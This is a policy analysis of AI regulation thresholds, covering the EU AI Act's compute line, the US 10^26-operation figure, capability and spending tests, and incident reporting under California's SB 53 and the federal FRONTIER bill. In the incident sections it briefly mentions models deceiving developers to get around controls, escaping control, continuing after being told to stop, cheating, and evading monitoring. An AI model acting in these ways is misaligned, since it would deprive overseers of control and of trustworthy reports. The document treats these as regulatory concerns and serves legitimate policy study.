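The submission also argued that counting compute can discourage safety work. A provider whose model is just below 10^25 operations might avoid a small modification that improved safety if the extra training would take the model over the threshold. The AI company Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) had already argued that more training compute does not necessarily mean more risk. Both objections would apply equally if the threshold were raised to 10^26.

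Outside industry, CERRE, a Brussels think tank whose members include both companies and regulators, makes a related criticism in *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*. It argues that the compute rules may lock in particular technologies and business models, and may not reliably capture the level of risk. Erben and colleagues accept that the link between compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models gain ability by reasoning for longer during use, but they still consider compute the best proxy available before release.

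In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that national governments and outside experts had also pressed for an update to the threshold. The Commission had not committed to one, even though observers expected tens of models to exceed the threshold within months. Bertuzzi noted that keeping up with the market can conflict with giving companies predictable rules.

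### What changed in 2026

The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a simplification package known as the Digital Omnibus. The package did not change the capability test in Article 51, whose official text as of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. The package's main delays were to the Act's rules on AI systems for high-risk uses. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), most of those rules will now apply from December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028.

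The rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models, order providers to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

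The new powers largely settle who can check a provider's claims. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), officials can demand access to a model's weights (the numbers that training has adjusted), its source code and the infrastructure that runs it. They can ask for every level of access the provider's employees have. They can also make the provider switch off any logging that would reveal how officials are using the model, which makes it harder for the provider to learn the test questions. In urgent cases, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act.

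The Commission can appoint outside experts to run the tests. Before appointing them, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI providers during at least the previous 12 months. This may be awkward because many of the best testers work for or with those companies. The code's drafters had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and to pay much more for technical talent.

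As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the Commission has designated a model based on its capabilities, or that any provider has successfully rebutted the presumption. The Commission also does not appear to have published the list that Article 52 requires. A provider may have rebutted the presumption without the public knowing, since some decisions may be confidential and the Act protects trade secrets even in the published list.

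This lack of activity has ordinary explanations. The scientific panel, which has 60 members and can alert the Commission to a model, had only recently held its first meeting when enforcement began. The best-known frontier models probably exceed 10^25 operations, so the Commission has had little need to classify them by other means. It would face a harder case if a model matched the leading ones with much less compute, because it would then have to choose the benchmarks and defend them against a provider with a reason to object.

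## The 10^26-operation line: how a fixed test goes out of date

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The order directed the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, and the 10^26 threshold applied only until the department set its own conditions. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that kept 10^26, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

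By then California legislators had copied the 10^26 threshold into SB 1047. The threshold became law in SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act uses it too. In July 2026 it appeared in a federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). None of these texts includes the lower biological figure, although it would have addressed part of Newsom's complaint about small, specialised models.

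When Biden signed the order, 10^26 operations was roughly five times what outsiders estimated OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) write that no research shows that models above that figure are especially likely to be catastrophic. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

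The threshold's main attraction was that developers could estimate before training whether a model would cross it. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token of training data. A model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^25 operations (6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3 × 10^13), just under the line. In their comments to the group that advised Newsom, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Arnold and Bernardo (2025) add that the compute used in training runs often differs by a factor of ten or more, so most developers can easily tell whether a law covers them. They also consider training compute hard to game because a model's capabilities still depend so heavily on it.

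### Leading models below the line

On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that these included models that set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, relays from another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, that the count includes reinforcement learning as well as initial training. Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, and a commenter in the thread guesses that its largest, Mythos and Fable, exceeded 10^26 operations.

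If so, Anthropic is still a frontier developer under California law, because one model above the line is enough. But the law's duties apply to frontier models, so some of a covered company's leading products can fall outside them. Anthropic can still apply its safety policy to those products, but the statute does not require it.

The disclosure also weakens the claim that compute is hard to dispute. McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute, as IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports, and large developers usually keep the figures secret for competitive reasons. A regulator with access to the records can count operations, but journalists and rival companies have to guess.

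When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called 10^26 a starting point. In June 2026 it published policy proposals that included a government power to block risky models (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Since that month it has recommended a line of 10^25. McCandlish argued that 10^26 alone misses capable models and had left the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face outside regulation. He expected the lower line to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

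David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, opposes the change. In October he wrote that Anthropic's draft bill, which uses the 10^25 line, would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In late November he put the leading models at about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed line (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*). That ratio may be right for the largest models, but it is far too high for the Claude models that Kaplan described. Sacks's worry about start-ups is stronger, since more of them will be able to afford 10^25 operations as computing gets cheaper.

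### What sixfold a year does to a fixed number

Training methods improve, so developers need less and less compute to reach the same level of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly by putting 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then fitted a simple equation:

C = k log F + b

Across three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with its own fixed recipe, a model's capability score rose by an estimated 0.168 for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training operations. Among the most capable models, better algorithms added 0.297 to the score each year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

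If the compute needed for a given result kept falling sixfold each year, a result that took 10^26 operations would take 10^26/6³, or about 4.6 × 10^23, after three years. A company could then match the original model with less than half a percent of the compute. A law with a fixed line would cover the original model but not the equally capable new one.

The real rate could be very different. Ho and colleagues' estimates run from no improvement to a fiftyfold improvement each year, mostly because the Llama families imply such different values of k. When they looked at the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, the central estimate was ninefold. Earlier progress in image classification was slower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match a 2012 classifier fell by a factor of 44 in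 seven years, or about 1.7 a year. At that rate, matching a model trained with 10^26 operations would still take about 2 × 10^25 operations three years later. These figures describe general ability, and the compute needed for a model to help with a particular weapon could fall faster or more slowly.

Lowering the line once, from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, would not solve the problem, because it would make up for about 15 months of progress at sixfold a year.

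There is also a case for raising the threshold. As companies buy more and cheaper chips, more models cross any fixed line, and Arnold and Bernardo expect some large models to pose few or manageable risks. The threshold has to rise with the largest training runs if legislators want to cover only the few most advanced models, but it has to fall as methods improve if they want to cover every model above a certain level of ability. In 2023 drafters did not have to choose between these aims, because no known model had reached 10^26 operations.

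### What goes into the count

Like SB 53, the FRONTIER Act counts the compute a developer uses for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial modifications, as well as for the original training run. Counting later training matters more than it used to. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that when compute thresholds were new, people assumed initial training used about 99% of the compute, but by mid-2025 observers put later training's share at 10 to 20%.

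Counting later training prevents a developer from staying under the line by splitting the work into stages. But many in the industry expect reinforcement learning to deliver large gains for relatively little compute. If they are right, even an accurate total would understate what the model can do. The count also leaves out the computing a model uses when it answers questions. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better when it has longer to reason. The smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at mathematics and programming, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think its training almost certainly used fewer than 10^26 operations.

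Distilled models are harder to classify. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. Suppose a company spends 3 × 10^26 operations on a large model and 2 × 10^25 on a small one that learns from it. The small model is a new model, not a modification of the large one, so the FRONTIER bill is most naturally read as counting only the small model's own 2 × 10^25 operations. Yet the small model could inherit much of the large model's ability. (Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the final training run does not reflect all the compute behind them.) The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if they cost more than $5 million in compute.

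Other cases have no obvious answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the compute used to generate artificial training data, or a failed run that engineers restart from an earlier point. If models go on learning while people use them, training may never end. Drafters could settle each question, but states might settle them differently, so that the same model would be a frontier model in one state but not another. Developers would also have a reason to prefer whichever method kept them below the line.

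### Other measures, and how companies could game them

Kaplan's disclosure was part of a debate about what developers should measure if they want to slow down together. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Companies would not cross a limit until they could better understand and monitor their models.

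*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but identifies drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) notes a larger gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal losses but scored 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning.

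Conversely, METR estimates that OpenAI's loss has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025, with no matching acceleration in measured capabilities. Researchers do not agree on why.

According to Radar Digital, Kaplan proposes combining measures of what the finished model can do, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new models AI does itself. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal processes would take part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also includes AI's share of development work, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its compute.

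These measures are closer to what legislators worry about than an operation count, but they are much harder to put into a statute. A company can report its compute as one number, but an estimate of how much of its research AI is doing depends on how somebody divides the research into tasks and judges whether AI or a person led each one.

A proxy can stop tracking its target for two reasons. Technology may change the relation between them, as better algorithms have done with compute, even if nobody is trying to avoid the law. Or people may change their behaviour because of the rule. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which has safety problems of its own. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) supports loss limits as part of a larger scheme but points out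 that a company could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly, and so look weaker than it was.

So far, the 10^26-operation line seems to have become outdated mostly because the technology changed. Companies already want to train efficiently because compute is expensive, and there is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small to avoid SB 53. A much heavier duty at the same line could lead companies to keep their models below it.

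### Who may change the number

The mildest way to keep a threshold current is to require a report on it. California's Department of Technology, for example, must report each year on the definitions in SB 53. Only the legislature can act on the report, so the decision stays with elected politicians, who may have other priorities.

Letting an agency update the threshold can be faster. Under the FRONTIER bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could change the compute threshold by regulation and would have to review it at least every two years. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, it could improve 36-fold between reviews. Any change would have to go through ordinary federal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, invites comments, responds to the significant ones and explains its final choice. This often takes a year or more. The new threshold could take effect no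 sooner than 180 days after the rule is final, and efficiency would improve by another factor of 2.4 in that time.

Courts limit what an agency can do with such a power. Congress must give the agency an "intelligible principle", a fairly undemanding test that the Supreme Court reaffirmed in 2025. Judges can strike down a rule if the agency ignored important evidence or failed to explain itself. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), they no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, although they still respect discretion that Congress has clearly granted. For decisions of vast economic and political significance, the Supreme Court also demands clear authorisation. An agency that adjusts a number under criteria in the statute is therefore much less likely to lose in court than one that reads a new capability test into a vague phrase. If Congress wants an agency to have the power to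 replace compute with a capability test, the statute should grant that power explicitly.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary raise the compute threshold but not lower it. The new level is supposed to cover the models that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that do not, "taking into account advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". But better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. If a model trained with 10^25 operations turned out to give novices serious help with a pathogen, the Under Secretary would have to ask Congress to act.

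The best argument for a one-way power is that it reassures small companies. Arnold and Bernardo list fear of agency overreach among the main barriers to updating, along with uncertainty for business and agencies' lack of expertise. But they suggest a less restrictive remedy, a clause that confines future updates to the law's purpose. For example, an agency might be allowed to extend coverage only to models that are the most advanced in some domain or that substantially increase a named risk. The FRONTIER bill already ties the threshold to catastrophic risk, so a power to lower it would still have had limits.

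A sunset clause makes a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it. This forces legislators to revisit the law, but they can renew it without rethinking it. When surveillance powers in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 were about to expire, Congress made most of them permanent. If legislators cannot agree on a renewal, the whole law lapses, including useful parts such as incident reporting. Drafters could reduce that risk by letting only the threshold expire and naming a lower default to replace it.

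Legislators could also write a formula that lowers the threshold every year. Companies could then plan ahead, and nobody would need to make a new rule. But with estimates ranging from one to fifty, any rate would be a guess, and the agency or legislature would soon have to correct it.

### Whether a capability test would age better

A description of a capability can last for decades because better training methods do not make it obsolete. For example, the phrase "gives a novice serious help in making a biological weapon" will mean much the same in 2036 as it does now. For this reason, Arnold and Bernardo rate capability thresholds as more adaptable than compute thresholds.

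The tests go out of date much faster than the description. Ho and colleagues write that models master most recent benchmarks within one or two years. MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, lasted longer. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that the best score rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%. A statute with a pass mark of 85% would have singled out the leading models in 2023 but covered many ordinary ones two years later.

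Ho and colleagues' method shows why a test stops being useful as models improve. They model a score as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On a hypothetical benchmark with D = 1.5 and α = 4, raising capability from 1.0 to 1.5 raises the score from 12% to 50%. Raising it from 2.5 to 3.0 raises the score only from 98.2% to 99.8%, a difference that a few mistakes in the answer key could hide, even though half a unit is nearly a year of progress at the frontier.

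The same method could help remedy this. If a law set its threshold on the common scale, a regulator could replace outdated benchmarks without moving the threshold, provided that enough models had taken both the old and new tests. But a company's lawyers would quickly find weaknesses in the scale. It reduces ability to one number, although Claude models do better at programming, and worse on some image tasks, than their overall scores predict. It also depends on which benchmarks are included, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight even though no model had changed.

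Tests that can show a model is safely below a threshold are running out too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a LessWrong post, suggests testing models on unsolved problems. That would delay saturation, but regulators could hardly set a pass mark when nobody knows how hard the problems are.

Even with better tests, developers would have an incentive not to look for capabilities that would bring them under the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan object to this incentive because the public currently relies on developers to look. They would prefer a law that requires companies to investigate over one that applies only after a capability is found. Their objection is weaker when a company is already covered on other grounds and the law requires it to test.

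### Covering companies by their spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan would base the coverage test on the developer instead of its models. Their sample clause covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with finance, where products change quickly and many rules depend on the size of the institution. The clause would apply however the company trained its models, and would also cover dangers that do not belong to any one model, such as a stolen training method, a saboteur on the staff or a group of small models working together.

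They expect such a line to need fewer updates because companies change more slowly than models, but Anthropic's spending has grown quickly. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that pays for serving customers and would not count as research. Still, $1 billion was more than twice Anthropic's compute bill for all of 2023, and would cover only about nine days at the 2026 rate. If the rest of the industry grows in the same way, a fixed sum will cover more and more companies.

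Better algorithms also reduce costs. At a sixfold reduction each year, training that cost $1 billion would cost about $4.6 million three years later, even if chips got no cheaper. A small company could then reproduce a dangerous model while spending far less than the threshold. A spending threshold therefore works well for companies likely to discover new dangers but poorly for those that later reproduce those dangers cheaply. Arnold and Bernardo prefer compute to company size for a similar reason, that the special problems of advanced models come from the models and not from their makers, who vary a great deal.

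The sample clause also describes capability, because it defines the relevant research as research that aims to produce models with reasoning comparable to typical human cognition, or better. A company's aims are easier to establish than its results, since the company announces its aims to investors, but a court might still have to decide what "typical human cognition" means.

The FRONTIER bill combines the two approaches. Over a 36-month period, a "large" developer must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" developer must have had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. But both tiers apply only to a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A company that spent $10 billion on efficient models just below that line would be in neither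 tier.

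## California's SB 53 and the federal FRONTIER bill: developers' thresholds and incident reports

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts what California should do instead. Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed the bill, led the group with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Their California Report on Frontier AI Policy appeared in June 2025. Wiener's SB 53 put much of its advice into law that September, and the FRONTIER bill of July 2026 repeats many of SB 53's definitions almost word for word.

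Both texts require large developers to publish their own capability thresholds and follow what they publish. Both also require developers to report four types of incident to the government. Neither counts reaching a threshold as an incident, although drafts of SB 53 did for about seven weeks in the summer of 2025.

### What the experts recommended

The California Report neither proposed a capability threshold nor ruled one out. It discussed thresholds mainly as a way to decide which developers a law should cover. It suggested that training compute, if legislators used it at all, would work best as an easy first filter. It also said legislators should be able to replace the measure itself, not only update the number. In deciding which dangers to cover, they should consider marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what people can already do with older technology such as search engines.

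The group recommended requiring developers to report incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It pointed to other industries, where governments collect reports of medical complications, equipment malfunctions and near misses. A near miss, such as a theft that a company stops just in time, can reveal a weakness before anyone is harmed.

The group also quoted the companies' own warnings, two of which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection repeated in July 2025. Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached its early warning level for cyberattacks and that a later version might reach the critical level within months. OpenAI had said that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. A California State Senate press release quotes the group's finding that the evidence for such risks had grown even since its draft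 report in March. Google and OpenAI had published these warnings voluntarily, and a more secretive company could have withheld them.

### How a duty to report crossed thresholds came and went

The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 votes to 0 in May 2025, when the bill dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the safety duties on July 8. The amended bill would require large developers to publish a protocol describing their tests and safeguards, but it did not mention their thresholds.

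On July 16 Wiener agreed to amendments from the privacy committee. The committee observed that Google's and OpenAI's warnings had concerned thresholds rather than testing procedures, the bill's main subject. It also argued that publishing thresholds would let outside experts test the same models and check the companies' claims. Under the amendments, a developer had to publish its thresholds, how it would decide whether a model had reached them, and what it would do at each one. When it released a model, it had to disclose whether the model had reached a threshold and how it had responded. The amendments also added a fifth kind of critical safety incident, a model reaching one of the developer's thresholds for the first time, which the developer would have had to report to the Attorney General within 15 days.

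| | July 8 | After the committee's July amendments | September 5, as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's thresholds | Not mentioned | Publish them, with the planned response to each | Describe the approach to defining and assessing them |
| Report at release | Results of risk assessments | Also whether the model reached a threshold | Summaries of risk assessments and their results |
| Reaching a threshold is an incident | No | Yes | No |
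| Theft of model weights is an incident | Yes | Yes | Only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Independent audits | None | Yearly from 2030 | None |

The fifth incident was close to the mildest capability trigger a legislature could write. The developer would have had to file a report, exempt from the state's public records law, but not to stop work or add safeguards. The developer's own conclusion would have triggered the duty, so California did not need to choose a test or a score. The rule would have kept up with the technology as developers revised their thresholds. Weak tests, legal uncertainty and the risk of going out of date are therefore much less convincing explanations for its removal than they were for SB 1047.

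LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) lists further amendments on September 2 and September 5, one of which removed the fifth incident. In its September analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill had been narrowed "to address opposition concerns" and listed thirteen changes, but not the removal of the fifth incident. One listed change limits "certain categories" of incident to those that result in harm, and reaching a threshold does not in itself cause harm. Another merges the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of catastrophic risk, which would have left part of the deleted clause without a defined term. But the clause also covered thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the drafters could have kept that part.

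Lobbying is the most likely explanation, given what the committee wrote about the amendments as a whole, though the evidence about this particular clause is weaker. The California Chamber of Commerce and other trade associations complained in July that the incident triggers were vague, but they were responding to the July 8 text, which did not yet contain the fifth incident. In their September letter, quoted in the Assembly's floor analysis, they thanked legislators for recent improvements without mentioning the fifth incident. Wiener may also have decided that a test result did not belong in a list of incidents.

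Other changes match the trade associations' requests more closely. They had objected to describing safety measures "in specific detail", because the detail could tie a developer to an outdated method or help attackers. The signed law requires a large developer to describe only how it "approaches" each subject, and the associations welcomed the change. They had also objected to giving the Attorney General "unfettered" power to redefine which developers the law covered. The committee had noted in July that the Attorney General could base a new definition on capabilities. In September legislators replaced this power with an annual report from the Department of Technology, so California lost a way to adopt a capability threshold without passing another law.

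The same opponents wanted the bill to give more weight to capability in deciding whom to cover. The Chamber of Progress wanted a threshold based on a model's capabilities, how it is used and where it is deployed. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected that an operation count ignores capabilities, and suggested that the bill could anticipate national or international benchmarks. But it also called the bill's definition of dangerous capabilities vague. A precise, agreed benchmark would have addressed both complaints, but no one could offer one in 2025.

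### What survived into the signed law

The Assembly passed SB 53 by 45 votes to 7 on September 12, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes the next day by 29 votes to 8, according to LegiScan. Newsom signed it on September 29. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it a weaker sequel to SB 1047.

Large developers must still cover their thresholds in the frameworks they publish and follow. They must also describe how they apply safeguards based on the results and review them before deciding to release a model. Each year they must review the framework, and they must publish any significant change and its justification within 30 days.

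The law no longer expressly requires a developer to disclose that a model has reached a threshold. It does require developers to publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results when they release a model, so the public will probably find out if a model crosses a threshold in those assessments. But a developer could summarise the risk in general terms and leave out the threshold. The Assembly's floor analysis said the release report would describe whether a model had reached any threshold, and the Senate's floor analysis said developers must document safeguards when a model exceeds one. Both descriptions seem to be left over from the July text, and some legislators may have thought they were voting for a stricter duty than the bill contained.

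Merging "dangerous capabilities" into catastrophic risk also changed what the law covers. The July version of the bill defined a dangerous capability as a model's capacity to do certain things, including to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack". The signed definition covers the risk of an incident in which a model does one of the listed things, and for cyberattacks the model must act without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal uses a model to write malicious code and directs every step of the attack, the model's help does not meet that part of the definition, even if the damage exceeds $1 billion. The trade associations had argued that existing software can already assist in a cyberattack, which is true of simple tools but a poor reason to exclude much more capable ones.

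The FRONTIER bill restores some of this coverage. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes help that is not publicly available with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon" or a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. California's SB 53 instead requires "expert-level assistance" with weapons.

### When theft or loss of control counts as an incident

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER bill, H.R. 9925, in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. Its list of critical safety incidents has the same four parts as California's, but two of them do not require injury:

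| Incident | SB 53 | FRONTIER bill |
|---|---|---|
| Someone accesses, changes or steals model weights without permission | Only if this results in death or bodily injury | Always |
| A catastrophic risk materialises | Only if harm results | Only if harm results |
| The developer loses control of a model | Only if this causes death or bodily injury | Always |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this | Only if this demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk | The same |

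Suppose an intruder copies a model's weights and the company notices the same day. The FRONTIER bill would give the company 72 hours to report the theft. California's SB 53 requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury. If the thief used the model in an attack eight months later, it would be too late to recover the stolen copy. The company would have 15 days to report the attack after discovering it, but might never learn that its model was involved.

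California's injury requirement also excludes property damage. If a model escaped its developer's control and destroyed $400 million worth of business data without injuring anyone, the loss-of-control provision would not apply, and the damage would be too small to count as a catastrophe. The developer would have to report the incident only if the model had also deceived it in a way that demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. The July version of SB 53 would have covered the property damage, as well as theft of model weights even if no harm had followed.

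The experts who advised Newsom had praised systems that collect near misses, but the September amendments excluded most of them. The trade associations reasonably worried that developers would have to report incidents in systems that other companies ran. But a developer controls the weights it keeps on its own servers, so a theft from those servers is the developer's own incident. Legislators could have excluded other companies' systems without requiring an injury before a developer had to report such a theft.

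The federal definition has the opposite weakness. The FRONTIER bill does not define "loss of control", so a company might wonder whether to report an AI agent that kept working for ten seconds after an engineer told it to stop. An employee who opened a file of weights without permission would also count as unauthorised access. Requiring an injury before an incident must be reported gives companies more legal certainty, because injuries are easier to recognise. But companies can usually tell when somebody has taken a file, so for theft the added certainty doesn't seem worth the lost warning.

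The July text of SB 53 would have required developers to report any model's use of deception against their controls outside a suitable test. Developers often catch models cheating in small ways, so that rule could have produced many reports. Under the signed law and the FRONTIER bill, developers must report such deception only if they decide it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

The deadlines also start at different moments. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. The FRONTIER bill's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so it could not wait to finish investigating before reporting. The trade associations said that even 15 days might be too short to establish the facts. Both texts address this concern by letting developers amend a report. If an incident poses an imminent risk of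 death or serious injury, both allow only 24 hours to alert the authorities.

Both texts require smaller frontier developers, as well as large ones, to report incidents. But according to the Senate's floor analysis, California's penalties apply only to large developers. On that reading, a frontier developer with $400 million in revenue must report incidents under SB 53 but would not be fined for failing to do so. The FRONTIER bill would fine any frontier developer up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. A report ten days late could therefore cost $10 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation.

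### Quarterly notice of risks inside the company

SB 53 and the FRONTIER bill also call for regular reports, whether or not an incident has occurred. Under SB 53, large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates in writing. The FRONTIER bill has a similar rule, but the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to agree to any other schedule.

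These summaries can give the government advance notice of a powerful model before its release, even if nothing has gone wrong. A company may use such a model internally for months first, to write software or do research. The summary may well include the fact that the model has reached a threshold, since the company's framework has to cover risks from internal use. However, neither text lists what the summary must contain, so a developer could give its overall conclusion without the test results.

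The July version of SB 53 would have required developers to publish these assessments, with redactions. Legislators made them confidential in September, but the trade associations still objected, calling quarterly reports unnecessary and warning that criminals or foreign governments might steal them from the state. The concern about theft is fair, since the summaries could describe the weaknesses of unreleased models. It justifies good security and short summaries, but the state still needs the reports to give early warning of dangers.

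The Office of Emergency Services also has to understand the incident reports that developers send it. SB 53 requires the office to review them and, from January 2027, to publish an anonymised summary each year, but does not give it power to stop a model or order a test. The Assembly's floor analysis estimated that the office's work under the law might cost in the low millions of dollars a year, depending on how many people it needed.

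### Auditors and a judgement about adequacy

A developer's published promises do little good if nobody can tell whether it has kept them. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that California will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers' tips and the Attorney General's suspicions to find out. The July amendments had included yearly independent audits from 2030, in which auditors would have checked whether a developer substantially followed its protocol and identified passages too unclear to check. Identifying unclear passages could have discouraged vague promises, but legislators dropped the audits in September.

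The FRONTIER bill would introduce two kinds of outside review. Under one, every large developer would hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it had followed its framework. The auditor could see unredacted records and question staff, but could not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer would publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

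Very large developers would also need a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were adequate and report to the Under Secretary at least every six months. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. Applying it is much harder than doing a compliance audit. A reviewer can check a company's records to confirm that it ran a promised virology test, but would struggle to weigh the benefits of faster medical research against a small chance of a pandemic.

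The bill comes closest to a government capability trigger in its rules for these reviewers. A reviewer would have seven days to tell the Under Secretary if "emergent model capabilities" or other new information showed that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid. A newly discovered ability could therefore prompt a report before any incident, but it would not do so automatically. No special report would be due if a model reached the developer's biology threshold and the reviewer thought the existing safeguards were still good enough.

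Federal regulators could also influence the thresholds. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after the bill became law to set minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, including the part on thresholds, and would review them every year. The bill does not expressly allow or forbid setting a minimum level of capability. The Under Secretary might require only a clear explanation of each threshold, or might go further and require a company's biological threshold to cover serious help to a novice, but would then probably have to defend that reading of the statute in court. SB 53 contains no equivalent power because its sponsors deliberately avoided prescribing technical standards.

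The review system also has practical problems. Developers would choose among licensed reviewers, so reviewers might compete by being lenient. The bill tries to prevent this with conflict-of-interest rules and by letting the government revoke a reviewer's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately safeguarded. It also largely protects reviewers from lawsuits over catastrophes, which should attract more reviewers but removes one reason for them to be careful. Very large developers would not have to hire a reviewer until at least a year after the government had licensed one with room for new clients.

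### Whether reaching a threshold should prompt a report

The main defence of SB 53's approach is that disclosure suits a fast-changing technology, because companies can revise their thresholds without waiting for legislators. Anthropic, which supported the bill, also argued that competition might otherwise lead companies to "dial back their own safety and disclosure programs". This second argument is strong, because even companies that believe in disclosure may cut back if their rivals publish nothing. SB 53 requires a company to have a framework even if the company no longer sees value in one.

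But these arguments do not justify waiting until a model's release or the next summary to tell the government about a crossed threshold. Requiring an immediate report would preserve the flexibility that supporters wanted, because the company would still choose the threshold and the test. If a model crossed a threshold the day after a quarterly summary, the state might not learn of it for three months, whereas the deleted clause would have required a report within 15 days of the discovery.

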